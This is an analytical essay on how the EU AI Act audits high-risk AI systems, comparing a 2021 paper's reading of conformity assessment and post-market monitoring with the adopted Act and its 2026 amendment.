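# The role of auditing in the EU AI Act: conformity assessments and post-market monitoring

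## The 2021 proposal and the claim that it describes an auditing system

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most alone, and allows high-risk systems only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act enforces those requirements mainly through two mechanisms. A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets them before it goes on the market. Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data on how the system performs after release. Both duties fall mainly on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

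*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) examines how a provider can prove that it complies. Jakob Mökander was a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute; his co-authors were Maria Axente, Federico Casolari and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They wrote about the European Commission's draft of the law while the legislature could still change it. They were sympathetic to the draft, and they end the paper by endorsing the Commission's approach. Floridi had sat on the expert group whose ethics guidelines the Commission used in drawing up the requirements.

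They split the practical question into what is being evaluated, which metrics it is evaluated against, and who has which role. Their theoretical aim was to connect the draft with the academic literature on AI auditing so that the legislature could borrow from it.

### The law in outline

They analysed the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dates from 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article numbers changed between the two, with post-market monitoring moving from Article 61 of the proposal to Article 72 of the Act.

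The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then amended the Act. The Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June. The amendment was signed on 8 July and has been in force since 27 July. Its most important effect on auditing is to delay the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses are listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that belong to regulated products. As of December 2026, no provider has yet had to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment under the Act, so the paper's reading can be tested against the legal text but hardly yet against practice.

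The Commission's draft distinguished three levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk, which means a ban. Examples are general social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification of people in public places by the police.
- High risk, which means market access only after a conformity assessment.
- Low or minimal risk, which means few duties or none. A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, for instance.

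European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, presents the Act as a four-level pyramid because it gives the transparency cases their own level. The Council and the Parliament also added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The paper predates that chapter and does not cover it.

A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a medical device or a toy. It also counts as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, access to education and the profiling of people by the police. The Commission and the paper both call the Annex III systems "stand-alone". The Commission associated them mainly with risks to fundamental rights. For example, a bad recruitment tool may discriminate against thousands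 of applicants without injuring anyone.

### The argument

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a structured process that checks whether an entity's past or present behaviour and performance are consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. They adapted this definition from a 2020 report on verifiable claims about AI by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which dealt with audits of organisations. They widened it to also cover audits of a person, a unit within an organisation or a technical system. The broader definition is necessary because the proposal regulates both companies and software. Some of its requirements concern how a provider runs its business, while others concern how well a particular system withstands an attack.

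Both mechanisms fit the definition of auditing, which requires only a structure, a subject and a norm. A conformity assessment under Article 43 of the proposal follows a set procedure to check a system and its provider's documented quality management procedures against legal requirements. Post-market monitoring follows a written plan to check the same system against the same requirements once it is in use.

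An auditing system also needs auditors and someone to approve them. The authors point to the proposal's notified bodies, outside organisations that a national authority designates to carry out conformity assessments. They write that these bodies could as well have been called "auditing bodies", given their tasks. The designating authority does roughly what is called accreditation elsewhere. The authors conclude that the proposal sketches a Europe-wide ecosystem for auditing AI, "albeit in other words". They wanted the EU to make this explicit and to plan for it.

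| Mechanism in the 2021 proposal | Who does the checking | When | Matching audit term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity assessment by internal control | The provider | Before release | Internal audit |
| Conformity assessment with a notified body | A designated outside organisation | Before release | External audit |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider | Throughout the system's life | Continuous auditing |

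The paper words these matches cautiously, calling internal control "akin to" an internal audit and saying that monitoring shares the "methodological logic" of continuous auditing. Still, the right-hand column mixes labels for who the auditor is ("internal" and "external") with one for timing ("continuous"). In post-market monitoring, the provider is also checking itself. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups monitoring with internal conformity assessment as first-party audits. It takes up the earlier paper's reading but disputes that such a system gives enough oversight. Only the notified-body route brings in an outside auditor, and under Article 43 most stand-alone systems do not have to take it.

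The proposal uses the word "audit" in a few places. Annex VII requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits of a provider's quality management and deliver an audit report. In the explanatory memorandum, the European Commission defends internal checks for stand-alone systems partly by arguing that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". This most naturally suggests that outside experts would do the auditing once there were enough of them, and that internal checks would substitute for it until then. On that reading, the Commission did not consider internal control a form of auditing.

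### Whether a self-check is an audit

The argument's weak point is that its definition of auditing excludes very little. The definition sets no condition on who does the checking, what they get to see, or whether anyone outside learns the result. Conformity assessments and post-market monitoring do meet it, but so would nearly any organised compliance check, such as a restaurant manager going through a hygiene checklist every evening or a factory testing every hundredth kettle.

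In finance, the word "audit" implies more, above all that the auditor is independent of the company whose accounts are under review. EU law also uses the word in this sense. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Hartmann and colleagues describe the rules for these audits. The platform picks its own audit firm, but the firm must have no conflict of interest and must have proven technical competence, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm gets access to all relevant data and premises, then delivers an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative, the firm also recommends measures. The platform has a month to act on the recommendations, and if it does not follow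 them, it must justify this and name alternatives.

Internal control includes nothing like this. However, the two laws now connect in one case, when an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A recital of the 2026 amendment makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. For these systems, the European Parliament and Council rely on audits in the demanding sense, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act.

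Several writers on AI auditing would side with the stricter usage. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) requires even internal auditors to be independent, meaning that they must have no conflict of interest with the department under review. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes internal audits as self-assessment, along with audits by outside contractors unless robust safeguards protect the contractors from conflicts of interest. It lists possible safeguards, including a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by the government.

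Brundage has since adopted a narrower concept of auditing, at least for the most capable systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the auditing of such systems as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They distrust companies that check "their own homework". But their general definition of an audit is looser and requires only a "qualified party", so the 2021 paper's usage is not simply out of date.

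Researchers define internal and external auditors differently. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an internal auditor as anyone with a contract with the audited company, so a notified body engaged by a provider would count as internal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the same body external, and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, such as a regulator. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together, found that over half of the documents it covered do not specify the auditor's role. Most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor, and the review concludes that they look more like evaluations than formal audits. Mökander and colleagues therefore followed a common practice, though the review considers it a defect.

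The paper answers the objection about independence by arguing that internal and external audits have complementary strengths. External auditors have less reason to make the results look good, so formal certification usually relies on them, but they often cannot see how a company develops its systems and therefore have little influence on design. Internal auditors can follow development and affect decisions early, but the risk of collusion is greater. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) similarly concludes that internal auditors know the system best but have compromised independence, and that making them answer to the board instead of management could help.

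This answer is right but incomplete, because one of the two weaknesses is easier to fix than the other. A legislature can order a company to open its files to an outsider, as Article 37 does, and the proposal itself obliged providers to give notified bodies the documents and resources they need. Using legislation to make a company's own staff impartial about a product it wants to sell is much harder. The case for internal audit is also strongest when the auditors are separate from the engineers whose work they check, which the paper's definition does not require.

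### The rival description

The proposal can be read more simply as product-safety law extended to software. Most EU rules on products such as toys and medical devices share a template, the New Legislative Framework. The legislature sets essential requirements, and European technical standards fill in the detail. The manufacturer or a notified body then checks conformity, the product gets a CE mark, and market surveillance authorities deal with products that turn out to be unsafe. The European Commission stated that its regime for stand-alone systems follows this model. The proposal's vocabulary comes from the model, and self-assessment is so common in the proposal because it is an ordinary route to market in product law.

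Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission may have had good reasons for its choice of words, and that its language echoes EU legislation on market surveillance and product compliance. The proposal can be described as both product regulation and an auditing system, since a toy maker's conformity assessment also meets the paper's definition of an audit. But EU toy law then describes an auditing system too, so the thesis is not a finding about AI in particular. It is better read as a translation of the proposal into the vocabulary of auditing, together with a recommendation.

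Translating the proposal's product-law terms into auditing terms is useful because the two fields raise different questions. Someone who thinks in terms of product safety sees a provider's self-check as normal, whereas an auditor asks who checked, against what baseline, and with what interest in the outcome. Those questions matter more for a recruitment tool than for a kettle, whose faults are usually obvious. Four staff members of Germany's national accreditation body have criticised the product-law model from within. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act's reliance on procedures from other product laws leads to a risk classification that neglects risks specific to AI. They also doubt that several of those procedures suit AI systems.

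Looking at the proposal as auditors, Mökander and colleagues found seven areas that needed further guidance:

1. Level of abstraction: requirements too general to check in practice
2. Material scope: a very broad definition of AI and a fixed list of high-risk uses
3. Conceptual precision: vague legal terms
4. Procedural guidance: missing detail on how to carry out the checks
5. Institutional mandate: unclear powers for the new European AI board and no oversight of voluntary codes
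6. Resolving tensions: no help with conflicts between values such as accuracy and privacy
7. Checks and balances: heavy reliance on providers' own assessments

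## Conformity assessment: when providers check themselves and when outsiders do

How much the seventh gap matters depends on how many providers may assess their own systems. Article 43 of both the 2021 proposal and the Act determines this. It assigns each high-risk system to the procedure in Annex VI, the procedure in Annex VII, or the procedure of an existing product law.

### The two procedures

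Both annexes cover the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The quality management system is the provider's set of documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its systems. The technical documentation is a file on one system that explains what the system is for, how the provider built it and the reasons for the main design choices.

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider takes three steps:

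1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the legal requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation.

No outsider takes part, and the annex has no rule about which employees do the assessment, so the engineers who built a system may also approve it.

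Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body and submits documents on its quality management system and on each AI system. The body first decides whether the quality management system is adequate, then examines the file on each AI system. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, valid for at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

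The remaining steps are the same on both routes. The provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements, and takes responsibility for that claim. It must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking, which shows that a product may circulate freely in the EU. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can see whether an outsider took part. Providers of Annex III systems also have to enter them in an EU database.

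### Three systems under Article 43

A filter that ranks job applications falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment. Article 43(2) assigns points 2 to 8 to internal control, so the provider carries out the check. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, part of its online help desk for the Act, states that such providers "must follow an internal control conformity assessment without involving a notified body". The same rule covers systems used to grade exams, decide on welfare benefits and assess asylum applications. A provider can still voluntarily hire an outside auditor, but the audit does not replace the internal check.

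Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watch list, falls under point 1 of Annex III. Article 43(1) lets providers of these systems choose between the two procedures only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when standards are missing or inadequate. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied the relevant standard only in part, it must go to a notified body, so delays in standards lead to more outside assessment for biometrics. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part, a requirement that the 2021 proposal lacked.

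Under the Annex VII procedure, the provider may normally choose any notified body. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. A provider that has applied the standards in full can choose internal control instead of the Annex VII procedure, even for a face-matching system it sells to the police.

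Software that flags possible tumours in X-rays is a medical device, and device law already requires a notified body for it. Article 43(3) keeps that procedure and adds the AI requirements to it, so the manufacturer goes through one assessment instead of two. The notified body also gains the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. The EU's 2026 amendment widened this assessment to include the quality management system that the Act requires and the surveillance of that system after approval. It also settled that the product law's procedure applies when a system is both part of a regulated product and on the Annex III list.

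But the product route does not always involve an outsider. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment adds that a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

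The 2026 amendment removed machinery from this arrangement by moving it to the part of Annex I where almost none of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect there include the technical requirements, quality management and post-market monitoring, but not Article 43, so who checks an AI-controlled machine will depend on machinery law.

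### Where the 2021 paper misreads Article 43

Mökander and colleagues describe the rules for stand-alone systems differently. In their account, any provider of such a system may use a notified body, but may choose internal control only if the system fully complies with the requirements. If the system complies only partially, or if harmonised standards do not yet exist, the provider must use a notified body. They object that this rule is somewhat circular, because a provider cannot know whether its system complies before anyone has assessed it.

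The 2021 proposal in fact offers the choice for biometrics alone, as the Act does, and assigns points 2 to 8 to internal control whether or not standards exist. For biometrics, the choice depends on whether the provider has applied the standards, which is different from complying with the requirements. The provider knows before the assessment begins which standards it has applied, so most of the circularity disappears. A little remains because the provider itself judges whether it has applied a standard in full. If it wrongly concludes that it has, it can avoid the notified body that might have noticed the mistake.

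The European Commission's explanatory memorandum makes the rule easy to miss. It states that remote biometric identification "would be subject to third party conformity assessment" but does not mention the choice in Article 43(1). The paper reports that intended use seems to determine which type of assessment applies, and recommends clarifying this.

The misreading makes the law look stricter than it is. Seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment and exam grading, require no notified body even when standards are late, and this will remain so unless the Commission changes the rule. If the paper's account were right, every recruitment filter and exam-grading system would have to go to a notified body while standards were lacking, and Europe would have needed a large auditing profession from the first day. The paper's seventh gap, that most providers of high-risk systems will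 check themselves, is therefore correct and larger than its description of the procedures implies.

Article 43(2) of the 2021 proposal made the conformity assessment of banks' credit-scoring systems part of the banking supervisor's regular review. The adopted Act dropped this external check, so a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system uses internal control like other providers.

The paper also states that the national supervisory authority should not conduct conformity assessments. This is generally right, since the proposal barred notifying authorities from offering them, but it omits the exception for police, immigration and asylum uses, where a public authority acts as the assessor. This is the only case where the law provides for a state audit before release, and it covers systems the state uses to exercise power over individuals.

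### Who the outside assessors are

To become a notified body, an organisation applies to the notifying authority of its member state and describes the procedures and AI technologies for which it claims competence. The authority checks its staff, independence and liability insurance, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The body must be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors. The Commission publishes the list of notified bodies and can investigate any whose competence is in doubt.

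Accreditation and notification are separate decisions, even when the national accreditation body is also the notifying authority. An accreditation certificate attests that an organisation is competent, and the organisation can attach it to its application for notification. The organisation can issue certificates under the Act only after it has been notified. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that the testing company DEKRA is the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems, but accreditation alone does not make DEKRA a notified body.

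Setting up these institutions has gone slowly. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, some member states had not yet formally designated their authorities. Without a notifying authority, a country's testing companies have nowhere to apply. The 2026 amendment includes several measures to speed this up.

A body that wants designation under both the Act and a product law can now submit a single application and go through one joint assessment, if the product law offers such a procedure. One designation under the Act then covers all the product laws under which the body is already designated.

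Bodies already designated under product laws, such as those for medical devices, may also assess the AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and competence in AI. The new Article 43(3) requires these bodies to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 instead describes a power to assess that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end half a year before the rules for products begin to apply. The article is the binding text, and it sets only a deadline for applying. It leaves open whether a body may continue assessing while its application is pending.

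The amendment also introduces competence codes, in a new Annex XIV. Some codes cover product laws, others cover types of biometric system, and a third set covers technologies such as image processing, generative AI or agents. A body that wants to assess face-matching software would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for images and video. The codes should stop a specialist in rule-based software, for example, from certifying a large language model. Recruitment, education and credit scoring have no codes because notified bodies have no role there.

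The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, is now responsible for the outside assessment of some systems. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. The rule applies only where Article 43 already requires an outside assessment, which in practice mostly means biometrics. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but no longer hires its own assessor. This weakens the incentive for notified bodies to be lenient, which remains under the ordinary Annex VII procedure because a body known to be strict may lose customers.

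### How good a self-check is

The best argument for self-assessment is that too few people are qualified to do outside assessments. The Commission wrote in 2021 that the capacity of notified bodies had to grow over time, and in 2026 the legislature gave delays in the national "conformity assessment frameworks" as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If every recruitment filter had needed a certificate, many would now be waiting for one. But the law itself partly causes the shortage. Testing companies have little reason to train auditors of recruitment software while no provider has to buy an audit, so the expertise may not develop on its own.

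Access to internal processes is a weaker argument, because Annex VII gives notified bodies a legal right to see the data and, if necessary, the model.

Providers can intervene early, which is a good reason to require internal checks. A provider that uses a notified body must still run its own quality management system, so adding an external check does not give up this advantage. The choice is between an internal check alone and an internal check followed by an external one, and the main objections to the second option are cost and delay.

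Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest. An employee who finds a serious fault shortly before launch has to report it to people who want to launch. Mökander and colleagues add that rapid technological progress leaves companies little time for robustness and ethics. They also warn of deliberate cheating, citing Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. That example is a weak argument against self-assessment, because Volkswagen was deceiving official tests. Outsiders did not notice for years, which suggests that external assessment reduces the risk of collusion but still leaves a risk of fraud.

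The law relies on penalties to counter the conflict of interest. The paper gives the maximum fine as 30,000 euros or 6% of annual turnover, but this is a slip: the figure in the proposal is 30 million. The Act changed the amounts, and for a company the higher of the two limits normally applies:

| Breach | 2021 proposal | The Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned use of AI | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% |
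| High-risk system with inadequate data | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Breach of other high-risk requirements | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The lower limit applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", except for banned uses. The legislature thus raised the fines for banned uses and cut those meant to keep providers honest when they assess themselves. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for training a recruitment filter on inadequate data fell from €600 million to €300 million. Even a fine that large deters providers only if an authority is likely to find the fault, and under internal control no authority has to look at the file before release.

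### The remedies and what became of them

Mökander and colleagues proposed two ways to strengthen the procedure. One was to disclose the assessment process to the public, including the trade-offs a provider made in designing its system. The other was to have independent third parties conduct ad hoc audits of providers' quality management systems.

The Act did not take up the first. The EU database, which was already in the proposal, gives the public a description of each system and a copy of its declaration of conformity. It does not contain the technical documentation or the reasoning behind the assessment, which the provider keeps. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are listed in a section the public cannot see.

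The 2026 amendment reduced what some providers must disclose. The Act lets a provider conclude that a system whose use is listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must still register the system, and the public entry originally had to include a short summary of the grounds for that conclusion. The amendment removed the summary and the list of member states where the system is available. The legislature considered the shorter entry more proportionate, and authorities can still request the provider's full assessment. The entry must also still name the legal condition on which the provider relies, for instance that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. But a job applicant or a journalist can no longer read why the provider thinks its software meets that condition. This matters because a provider that exempts itself in this way also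 skips the conformity assessment.

The second remedy is now partly in place. Since July 2026 the AI Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises. Their audits can cover systems that never required assessment by a notified body, such as a recruitment tool that a large AI company builds on its own model. However, the AI Office is not required to order these audits, and recruitment tools from ordinary software firms are outside its remit.

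Article 43(6) has contained a more general solution since the 2021 proposal. It allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to points 2 to 8 of Annex III without a new law. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It had not used the power by July 2026, when a recital of the amendment still described biometrics as the only Annex III systems that involve notified bodies. There will be little evidence about how well internal control works before the rules apply in December 2027. The power initially runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has no deadline to act, and it would also have to add new competence codes before a body could seek designation for, say, recruitment software.

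Critics disagree about how the Act should change. In a study from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Hartmann and colleagues call for it to provide for third-party audits of at least high-risk systems, with access to data and models. They want these audits to involve researchers and civil society as well as commercial assessors. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give Brussels more time.

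The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Raposo objects to how much the law requires, while Hartmann and colleagues are concerned with who checks compliance. A legislature could cut some requirements and have an outsider check the rest. The 2026 amendment mostly did neither for stand-alone systems. It simplified paperwork for smaller companies, postponed the rules and left Article 43(2) unchanged.

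## Post-market monitoring: checking systems after release

A conformity assessment covers a system as it is on release. The system's performance can change later even if nobody modifies the software. A hiring system, for instance, may perform differently once employers start receiving applications in a new format. Post-market monitoring is meant to catch such changes. It matters most for the stand-alone systems that no outsider has examined before release.

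### The mechanism

The duties come from Articles 61 and 62 of the European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the proposal that the paper analyses. They are now in Articles 72 and 73 of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives their current wording. The process has six steps:

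1. **Plan.** The provider writes a monitoring plan suited to the technology and its risks. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the conformity assessment.
2. **Logs.** The system automatically records its operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
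3. **Data from deployers.** Deployers monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. The provider can also use other sources.
4. **Analysis.** The provider evaluates whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The Act added that this includes interaction with other AI systems, where relevant.
5. **Corrective action.** A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.
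6. **Incident report.** The provider reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

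| Incident | Latest report under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The 2021 proposal gave providers 15 days to report in every case. A provider that lacks details can now send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so under the Act their manufacturers report only breaches of fundamental rights.

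The 2026 amendment delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, so Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They bind hardly anyone yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed sections, and Article 111 exempts most systems that reach the market before those rules start.

### What kind of audit monitoring is

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three approaches to auditing AI. A functionality audit examines the rationale for using a system, a code audit reviews its source code, and an impact audit investigates the types, severity and prevalence of its effects. For a hiring tool, an impact audit might count how many qualified applicants the tool rejects in each group. Mökander and colleagues argue that conformity assessments contain elements of functionality and code audits, and that post-market monitoring adds an element of impact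 auditing. They consider this especially important for systems that keep learning after release.

This claim fits well for functionality, since the technical documentation must explain the system's purpose and main design choices. It fits less well for code, because internal control requires the provider to examine documentation, not to review code. Even a market surveillance authority can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and other tests and checks have proved insufficient.

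Monitoring is also a weaker impact audit than the definition suggests. Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems. Those include risk management, so harm to people is relevant, but the article does not require the provider to measure how many people the system has harmed or how badly, or to compare error rates between groups. In a footnote, Mökander and colleagues suggested adding observation-based impact audits to the monitoring plan, for example with "oversight programs" that continuously evaluate a system's outputs, but Article 72 leaves this to the provider.

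Post-market monitoring has been likened to continuous auditing, in which checks run throughout a system's operation instead of at a few fixed dates. Automatic logs make this possible, and the provider must collect data throughout the system's lifetime. But the Act sets no minimum frequency for analysing the data, so it doesn't explicitly prohibit a provider from checking its logs only once a year, which would be closer to a periodic audit.

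### A hiring tool that gets worse for one group

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool to 200 employers in several EU countries. At release, the tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants in every ethnic group. A year later, the rate for one minority has risen to 20% because a new application form makes the tool misread foreign diplomas.

If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider will normally hold the logs. If it runs on the employers' computers, each employer will hold its own, though a contract can arrange this differently. The logs must be kept for only six months, so after a year those from the first months may be gone, and investigators would be unable to compare them with the new ones.

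An employer is unlikely to notice the problem. If it gets 40 qualified applicants from the minority in a year, the tool now wrongly rejects eight of them instead of about three. The employer does not interview the people it rejects, so it rarely learns that they were qualified. The provider could see the pattern by pooling data from all 200 employers, where wrongful rejections would rise from 640 to 1,600 among 8,000 qualified minority applicants. But it would need the employers' data, an independent measure of who was qualified, and information on ethnicity, which employers may not have collected. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made this somewhat easier by allowing deployers of high-risk systems, and not only providers, to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

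If the gap means the tool no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct the tool as soon as it finds the gap. Unequal error rates count as a serious incident only if they breach obligations such as those in EU anti-discrimination law, which is a legal judgement. If they do, the provider must also report the incident as soon as it considers a causal link reasonably likely, and within 15 days at the latest. Because the tool affects applicants in several countries, the case may be a "widespread infringement", which would cut the limit to two days.

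The report normally goes to the authorities of the countries where the harm occurred, and they inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights there. If the company built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it reports to the AI Office instead. The AI Office forwards the information to the authority of the country where the company or its representative is based, which may not be where the rejected applicants live.

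If an employer is the first to suspect a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The 2021 proposal required the employer to tell only the provider or distributor, unless it could not reach the provider.

### Providers as their own monitors

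The main objection to this system is that the provider has to look for faults that it would rather not find. The final reporting deadline starts when someone becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that analyses little data will have little to report. Article 72 does require the provider to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically", and the provider must take corrective action as soon as it has reason to suspect non-compliance. However, these duties have the same weakness as internal control, because an authority can punish a breach only if it finds out about it.

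Incident statistics will be hard to interpret because providers will supply most of the reports. A low number could mean either that systems are safe or that providers are not looking for incidents. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission listed the number of serious incidents first among its indicators for monitoring the law's implementation.

Providers also depend on deployers for data. Mökander and colleagues pointed out that providers often do not operate their own systems, so they need to instruct users clearly and cooperate with them. The Act now requires deployers to inform providers for monitoring purposes "where relevant", which the proposal did not. But it does not expressly require deployers to hand over their logs, so a provider that wants regular access to them should include this in the contract. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, which leaves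 providers with less information about some of the systems that can do the most damage.

The deployer's new duty to inform the authority directly is the best safeguard against a provider that doesn't report problems. But an employer that reports a biased hiring tool has to stop using it and may face discrimination claims, so it has reasons not to report. Applicants can also complain to the authority, and employers must tell them that a high-risk system is involved, but a rejected applicant sees only their own result, not the tool's error rate. The objection that monitoring relies too much on providers is therefore stronger for harms that appear only in statistics, such as discrimination, than for accidents, which victims, doctors or journalists are likely to notice without the provider's help.

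### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Under Article 43(4) of both the proposal and the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of the hiring tool could document that it will retrain the tool every month on new applications, and how it expects this to affect performance. Without this exception, the tool might need a new assessment every month.

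In the example above, the rising error rate would not by itself trigger a new assessment, because only the application form changed. The repair might trigger one if the provider retrains the tool in a way it had not planned and the retraining affects compliance. The provider would then carry out the new assessment itself, as it did the first one. If an employer made a substantial modification to the tool, it would legally become the provider and take over the provider's duties.

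Planned learning can reinforce a system's mistakes. A tool that learns from past hiring decisions may keep rejecting suitable candidates, because it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have performed. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible, so the exception does not permit a system to become steadily more biased.

Different rules cover systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start. Article 83 of the 2021 proposal exempted them unless their design or intended purpose changed significantly. Mökander and colleagues objected that this threshold was unclear and suggested asking whether a change may affect compliance, a test used in a recital on reassessment. Article 111 of the Act keeps the exemption but mentions only significant changes in design.

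A recital in the 2026 amendment clarifies that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the market. Later units of an exempt model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment, a monitoring plan or incident reports. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

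Recital 177 of the Act also resolves most of the paper's objection to the threshold. It treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is close to the test the paper suggested. The definition is an imperfect fit for systems that predate the rules, because they had no initial assessment in which their providers could have planned changes. The exemption gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, although the advantage is limited because software companies usually want to improve their products.

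### What became of the procedural complaints

The fourth gap the paper identified was that the proposal explained why providers should assess and monitor their systems but not how. Mökander and colleagues noted that it required providers to keep logs for an "appropriate" period without specifying how long that was or who would decide. The six-month minimum partly addresses this, but it is still unclear who decides when a system needs a longer period.

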